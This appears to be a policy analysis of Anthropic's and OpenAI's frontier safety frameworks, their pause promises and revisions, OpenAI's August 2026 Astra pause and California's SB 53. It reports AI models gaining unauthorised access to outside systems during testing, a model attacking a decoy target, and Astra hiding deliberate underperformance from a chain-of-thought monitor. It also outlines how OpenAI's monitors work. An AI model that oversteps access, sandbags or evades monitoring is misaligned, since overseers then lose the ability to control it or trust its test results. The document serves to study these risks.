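To make up for this, Anthropic added two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. The report covers its public models and some that it uses only internally, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may continue even if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, by arguing that its own contribution to that risk is small given its rivals' models. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Outside experts must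 review a report only if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic has met several. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its planned security research projects, which is an easy goal to meet. A harder goal was to be better at finding ways round its own filters than the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, which Williams and Freund see as a weakness of the whole arrangement.

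### Three promises that depend on rivals

In Appendix A to the policy, Anthropic says what it will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models past the AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed to get there, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
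- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's first promise is to slow down when it is ahead, whereas OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause was a promise to give way when a rival was ahead. Anthropic's promise requires a much smaller sacrifice, because a leader can spend part of its lead on safety and still be first. A company nine months ahead might spend several months on safeguards before the duty ended. A company six weeks ahead probably wouldn't count as clearly in the lead.

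The second promise takes effect only if Anthropic has a lot of evidence. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant rivals and is 90% sure of each one's safeguards. If these judgments are independent, it can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is hardly strong evidence. Under the 2024 escape clause, Anthropic had to point to a careless rival before it could relax, whereas now it must do more only if it is satisfied with every rival's safeguards. Neither promise requires any delay in a close race where some rivals are careless or secretive, which is the kind of race Anthropic says it expects.

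Still, the first promise is some evidence that competition was the cause, because in it the company says it would delay if it were far enough ahead. This promise is easy to make, since the situation may never arise, but no other frontier developer's framework described so far contains a comparable one.

### Later versions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic has changed the policy eight times since 2023:

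| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Levels, safeguards and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Looser testing rules, a first AI research threshold, a broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two AI research thresholds instead of one, and a new weapons threshold |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause; Risk Reports and Roadmap added |
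| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see complete Risk Reports |

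The May 2026 wording loosened the threshold in one way, since a model must now be able to replace scarce experts rather than significantly help a team. It also tightened the threshold by covering weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the February version covered only far more destructive ones.

The AI research threshold has changed the most. Until February 2026, the lower of two thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that when a model crossed it, it would write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, just as the rule was about to apply, version 3.0 removed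 the threshold. Anthropic had already published a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which covered part of what the affirmative case required.

The remaining threshold is higher. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If AI systems normally gain as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled rate means a year's gain equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because two ordinary years bring nine times nine. In July 2026, Anthropic added that the overall rate must actually double, so it isn't enough for AI to make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

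METR then examined the question with access to a private version of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require this review, so the company did more than it had promised. By METR's calculation, the private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as normal, against a threshold of 2 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

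On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts for future models. The public can't check those forecasts because Anthropic kept them confidential. Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but it quotes the filing directly.

Under the policy, Anthropic must now work through the plans in the last row of the table of thresholds, none of which is a pause. Williams and Freund note that the new threshold, as first written in version 3.0, was Anthropic's earlier working definition of the higher of its two old AI research thresholds. Reaching that old threshold would have required safeguards stronger than ASL-3. If the 2025 policy had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to finish those safeguards, pause or use its escape clause. It removed its promise to pause less than nine months before it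 would have had to make that choice.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues in its introduction that the risk to society depends on all AI developers, not just one. It says that if one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, which could leave the world less safe.

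One company's restraint can matter even though the total risk depends on every developer. Suppose four developers each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 18.5%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 14.3%. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the other three's risk above about 6.6% each, either because they hurried or because they lost the benefit of the fourth company's safety research. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how rivals would react, and the company gives no estimate of that.

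Williams and Freund think a pause could have pushed governments or other companies to solve the shared problem, because it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report concluding that the risk is too high would not have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. Karnofsky replied that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would "look deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He thought that some companies close behind would see the pause as an opportunity, and that the leader in a race is in a better position than a dropout to propose a draw. He accepted that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but did not think anyone could describe them well enough in advance to promise one. Neither side could cite a real case, since no frontier developer had tried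 a long pause.

The claim about lost research and influence is true of a pause lasting years, but it is weak for one lasting weeks. A company that stops training can go on studying the models it already has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, qualifies the point about influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because rivals have to match them. When a job candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. In a footnote he adds that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

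Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that as an argument against Anthropic's strategy, because if the company can raise standards from second place, it doesn't need to speed up the race by being first. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic must lead, but a weaker reply to the case against a long pause, which might leave the company much further back than second.

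The more serious difficulty is that, by Anthropic's own account, the situation in which a careful company pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". Anthropic thought the situation likely enough to prepare for, but the 2024 escape clause already covered it. The argument from competition supports having such a clause, but is not enough to justify removing the promise.

Anthropic also wrote that its higher safety levels might be impossible for any company to reach alone, and cited RAND's finding that the top security level is "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the old policy's implied level of security in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thought teams were distorting their priorities by working towards goals they could not meet. The difficulty of reaching these levels has only partly to do with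 competition. A company without rivals could wait for the security to become possible, though it would still lose years of income.

### A reason to lose count

Karnofsky, like Williams and Freund, argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and really pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They thought the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. Although their first reaction to the removal was rather negative, they preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly rather than keep one that nobody would honor.

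Later events give the point some support. In February, when crossing a threshold would have had expensive consequences, Anthropic found it hard to say whether a model had crossed one and concluded that it hadn't. In November, when the consequences were much milder, it declared a higher threshold met based on a forecast. There are other explanations for the change. The models had improved a great deal, METR had just published its doubts, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face lawsuits. But even if the motive was real, Anthropic gave up a lot by removing the consequences to deal with it. It could have kept the promise and let an outside body such as METR decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

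### The mast

Karnofsky accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for it. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way. Others said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few specific examples they had given.

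Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They were less troubled than other critics, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because of the escape clause. The clause is a fair defence of the 2024 text but a poor one of the 2023 text, which a reader could reasonably have taken as binding in anything short of a global emergency. Neither version really bound Anthropic, because its board could approve a new policy at any time, as it did. Karnofsky said that he had always expected the policy to change dramatically and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. If the staff who described Anthropic as tied to the mast believed otherwise, they meant something different by the promise than the people who wrote it.

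### Rivals after the retreat

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like its Risk Reports. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this worry, because its announcement of the change credited the 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight.

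The evidence since February 2026 is thin. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises to pause. This fits the worry that Anthropic's example would influence other companies, but both had already taken account of rivals in their 2025 frameworks. Showing that Anthropic's example caused the later changes would require something like a rival giving Anthropic's reasons as its own.

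### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back the model's training by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said the decision was proactive and not prompted by any incident. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and would try a 14-day waiting period before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one.

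The delay is evidence against the strongest form of the argument that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened. But the delay was six weeks, far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, and one morning's share price is weak evidence of how customers or rivals will respond. Anthropic also had reasons besides safety to delay. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. A company that relies on its reputation for safety to recruit staff can also be harmed by racing.

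Amodei did not restore the old promise. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise makes no exception for what rivals do, but it depends on the company's own belief, which outsiders can't test. The six-week delay is easier to check, and Anthropic said it might extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

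## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: a clause about rivals and a pause in August 2026

When Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI's own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, still required OpenAI to halt. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The second version also let OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival was careless. OpenAI first had to apply the framework's strictest rules in August 2026, when it found that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

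### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tests its models for three abilities that could lead to harm on that scale and describes two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

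| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
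| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must protect a High model against theft while developing it, and must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company.

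A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For all three abilities, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the framework doesn't contain a Critical standard, only examples of safeguards for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

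This is more definite than the Seoul commitments because OpenAI named the abilities that would make it stop, but it is less definite about when OpenAI may start again. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, found the second version better organised than the first but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not explain how sure it had to be that its safeguards would work.

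OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, although the first version had included a Critical threshold for it. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed answers from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. He reported that when he asked OpenAI's o3 model for its view, the output described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

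### Who decides

OpenAI starts with automated tests and collects the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

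The chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The main check on him is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI may consult outside experts, but they have no vote.

The system also depends on staff to run the tests, so it matters whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. Constantin reported that the company denied doing so.

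### The clause about rivals

OpenAI put the clause in a section called "Marginal risk". The company reasons that another developer might build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. This could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and its own safeguards would then prevent less harm. In that case OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires for the ability in question, on four conditions:

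1. It has "rigorously" confirmed what the other developer did.
2. It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

In its announcement, OpenAI summarised the clause with the words "we may adjust our requirements" and mentioned only a rival that releases such a system. Under the framework itself, a model that a rival has built but not released could also trigger the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

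Under the clause, if a rival is careless with a model that is good at hacking, OpenAI may relax its cybersecurity safeguards but not its safeguards against biological weapons. It must also remain more careful than that rival. OpenAI was more open about the clause than Anthropic had been about its footnote. It gave the clause its own section and listed its focus on marginal risk among the key changes.

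But OpenAI would judge the first two conditions itself, through the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive. It would often have little evidence, since companies keep many details of their security secret. OpenAI promises no outside review and no chance for the accused rival to reply. Outsiders could easily check only the third condition, because an acknowledgement is either public or not. They could check the fourth only as far as OpenAI and its rival had described their safeguards.

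There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. The company must acknowledge any use, so it has either kept its original requirements or broken the third condition.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, its considerations include the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This is part of the ordinary review, so none of the four conditions applies. The group could conclude that a moderate safeguard is sufficient because a similar model is already on sale, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. For a major release, OpenAI would have to publish its reasoning, but it could shorten or redact it.

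### A race to the lowest standard, or an honest warning

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100. OpenAI and another careful company with the same clause both score 80, and a careless company scores 20. If the clause's conditions are met, both careful companies can drop to 25, but neither can drop to 20 because each must stay above the rival it cites. The clause therefore lets one careless company set the standard for the others, though it doesn't allow an endless race to the bottom. If the careless company improved to 60, OpenAI would presumably have to go above 60 again.

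The second condition is supposed to prevent such a slide. It should do so for the risk that OpenAI's own model acts against its instructions, because, as in Google DeepMind's case, a rival's carelessness does not reduce that risk. The condition is weaker when several companies apply it in turn. If five companies relax their safeguards and each adds 2% to the overall risk, the total rises by about 10%, though each could believe its own share was too small to be meaningful.

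The clause also gives OpenAI a financial reason to judge its competitors' safety work harshly. This makes it poorly placed to "rigorously" confirm anything, particularly late in a race, when a halt would be most expensive.

The argument for the clause is that no company would keep an unconditional promise. In the earlier example, a careful company with a careless rival earns $2 billion but could earn $4 billion by skipping the safety work too. If it promises to accept the lower figure whatever happens, it will probably break or rewrite the promise. If it states in advance when it would give way, the public and governments know what to expect, and the company has to meet conditions it would not face if it rewrote the policy under pressure. The clause might also deter carelessness if rivals knew that OpenAI would relax its own safeguards in response, although the threat is mild because OpenAI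 promises to stay more careful than they are.

Anthropic's history weakens this defence, since the company removed its promise despite having an escape clause it had never needed. An exception may make a promise easier to keep, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will keep the rest. OpenAI's clause is more honest than a promise without exceptions, and it usefully requires a public acknowledgement. It would be much better if an outside body confirmed the rival's conduct, and if the same conditions applied when the Safety Advisory Group took rivals into account in an ordinary review.

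### What OpenAI paused

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was not involved in the incident. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

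The company paused several times, for different reasons, according to its updates. Most of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident | It restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the rest case by case |
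| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring after the incident | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | The preliminary finding about hacking ability | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | To gather more evidence that the models were aligned and the training secure | Until 28 August |
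| Some smaller experimental runs | To limit training while it raised its safety and security requirements | Still on hold on 1 September |

The sources are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). OpenAI did not give a start date for the longest hold. It can't have begun before 16 July, because OpenAI learned of its models' part in the incident only after Hugging Face, the company they attacked, reported it publicly that day. The hold therefore lasted between ten days and about six weeks.

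Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Throughout August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and any Astra work that met its new requirements.

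It is unclear how much the pauses delayed Astra. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it had never announced a release date. It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. The longest pause affected future versions, so it may have delayed the next model more than this one.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that raising its security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the July incident. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, and it doesn't include the cost of the pauses.

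OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring will keep using about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. The share across the whole company is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything it runs, and OpenAI said the figure varies widely between tasks. Competitive pressure still discourages this kind of monitoring, because a rival that skips it can use the same chips for research.

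### The safeguards OpenAI added

OpenAI tightened the isolation of systems that run code written by models and cut higher-risk work off from the internet. It restricted access to Astra's weights and encrypted them. It also began using its own models to attack its defences continuously to find weaknesses.

In the new monitoring system, detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

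OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and test runs in which models used tools. The 2025 framework already required protection against misbehaving models, but for cybersecurity it tied that requirement to "large-scale internal deployment", which a company could read as excluding tests. The incomplete monitoring may therefore not have breached the framework, but it showed a serious weakness in the rules.

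Astra itself also behaved better in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a decoy system nearby that they could attack instead. Sol tried to attack the decoy in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

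OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

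OpenAI saw this behaviour only when it asked for it, and in another test, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack on the decoy. But the result matters for any framework based on thresholds, because a company can't rely on its tests if a model can pretend to be less capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had limited time to test Astra, also found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra succeeded in evading it.

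### The framework that should have come first

OpenAI did not revise the framework before Astra crossed the threshold. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the old version, and two days later it released the model. Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's record that month and described the new safeguards as improvised when they were needed, whereas the framework had envisaged standards written beforehand.

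OpenAI can answer that it only wrote that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework first, which isn't quite a promise. It can also argue that nobody could have designed good safeguards for Astra in 2025, before such a model existed. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, and it doesn't have to do so in the framework itself. OpenAI described many of them in its public updates and says a confidential Safeguards Report contains more.

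These are reasonable points, but OpenAI had plenty of warning. It had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and by August the text was almost sixteen months old. The company still relied on it, and in May, when it published a narrower document for legal purposes, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

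The order of events also meant that the duty to halt never clearly applied, because at no point had OpenAI both declared a model Critical and admitted that it lacked adequate safeguards. On 7 August, it announced only that it could not rule out Critical ability, so it paused the work that fell short of its new controls and allowed the rest to continue. By the time it declared Astra Critical, it had decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. This may be because OpenAI prepared well, since the framework tells staff to start work on safeguards before a formal finding. But a company could also follow this order deliberately to avoid a halt, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

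They also could not judge whether the safeguards met a Critical standard, because OpenAI had never published one. According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

### Two formal delays

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the 2025 framework gives it. Under the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it belongs to the non-profit's board and can require OpenAI to reduce risks, including by halting a release. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, the board member who denied at the Musk trial that OpenAI had put profit before safety. He also testified there, on 12 May 2026, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee had delayed models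 in practice on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that he had met no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is some of the best evidence that part of OpenAI's safety system can slow the company down, because he was under oath and the committee owes its duty to the mission, not to shareholders. But he had an interest in showing that his committee worked, and it is not public which models were delayed, when, or for how long. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much to them.

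Kolter testified three months before the August pause, so the two delays are separate from it. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the July incident, but it is not known whether the committee had any part in the decisions to pause training and then resume. Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee could supervise the company closely, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff.

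### Kept under pressure, or written afterwards

OpenAI was under competitive pressure in August. On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI announced a pause in training. It did not invoke its clause about rivals. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

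OpenAI also seems to have applied the threshold strictly. Irregular, an outside security company that tested Astra, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold refers to hardened systems, OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra was only High, as a company looking for a way around its rules probably would have. OpenAI relied instead on its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

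But OpenAI also had strong reasons to pause that had nothing to do with the framework. The two-week pause followed the July incident, after which almost any company would want to secure its systems. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Rivals had begun to publicly support slowing down, which made a pause less risky for OpenAI's reputation.

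OpenAI chief scientist Jakob Pachocki and his colleagues said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. That is probably true of the Astra controls, which followed from the test results and the framework, but it is less convincing for the two-week pause.

The framework therefore had an effect, though a smaller one than the headlines about a pause suggested. It gave OpenAI a named threshold to check, a reason to tell the public before it was certain, and a duty to protect the model before release. OpenAI kept its pledge on those points under pressure. But it decided what counted as adequate protection only after it had the model, and it judged its own safeguards sufficient while wanting to sell Astra.

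Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the pause and argued that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than accepting a fixed delay. Her approach requires someone to set those standards first. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current protections from research to release but is not a new framework. The April 2025 framework contains the words "halt further development", and readers can check whether the rewritten version keeps them when OpenAI publishes it.

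## When a published safety promise becomes legally enforceable

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were not legally enforceable at first. A company that ignored its own rules risked embarrassment and resignations, but the breach itself was not an offence. California changed this with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can sue them if they don't.

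### How SB 53 works

California's legislature noted that the main developers already published safety frameworks, found their reporting inconsistent, and made publication mandatory instead of writing its own safety standards. Williams and Freund describe these company frameworks as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For a large developer, the law works like this:

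1. The company writes a framework on ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it will apply, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models internally.
2. The company itself chooses the thresholds and safeguards.
3. It publishes the framework and must "comply with" it.
4. It reviews the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.
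5. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played.

So a company decides freely what to put in its framework, but has a legal duty to do what it wrote.

For this purpose, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its developer is "large" if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report and notify the state of serious incidents, but the penalties section names only large developers. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with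 weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million each. Changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes at the annualised revenue of $65 billion that eWeek reported in August. The company in the earlier example saved $2 billion by skipping its safety work, so the state would have to prove at least 2,000 violations to cancel the saving. The legislature did not define how to count violations, and a court might treat one bad release as a single violation.

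The fine alone is therefore unlikely to change a big decision. A lawsuit could hurt a company more, because it can make internal documents and sworn testimony public. Outsiders learned from testimony at the Musk trial that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally delayed models, which OpenAI had not disclosed in its published reports.

### Employees who report a breach

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends partly on employees who report violations. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that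 it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors about the reports every quarter.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes a member of a preparedness team, but perhaps not an engineer who notices that someone skipped a required test. The legislature also removed contractors, who do some of the industry's testing, from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But they don't get the special protections,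 and nobody gets them for talking to a journalist, as the people who described OpenAI's shortage of computing power did.

### What it would have caught

SB 53 would have made some of the industry's earlier conduct illegal. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. Under the new law, a large developer must publish the report no later than the release. Google delayed its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro while calling the public release "experimental". Under SB 53, a model is deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google would have had trouble fitting a public release into that exception.

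SB 53 does much less to stop companies from rewriting their commitments. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it published the change with an explanation, which is all the law requires. It did the same when it removed its promise to pause. A company could change a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish its explanation three weeks later. Letting a commitment lapse is harder, because the framework and the reports are now compulsory. Companies can still read their commitments narrowly, but a judge may now decide what the words mean.

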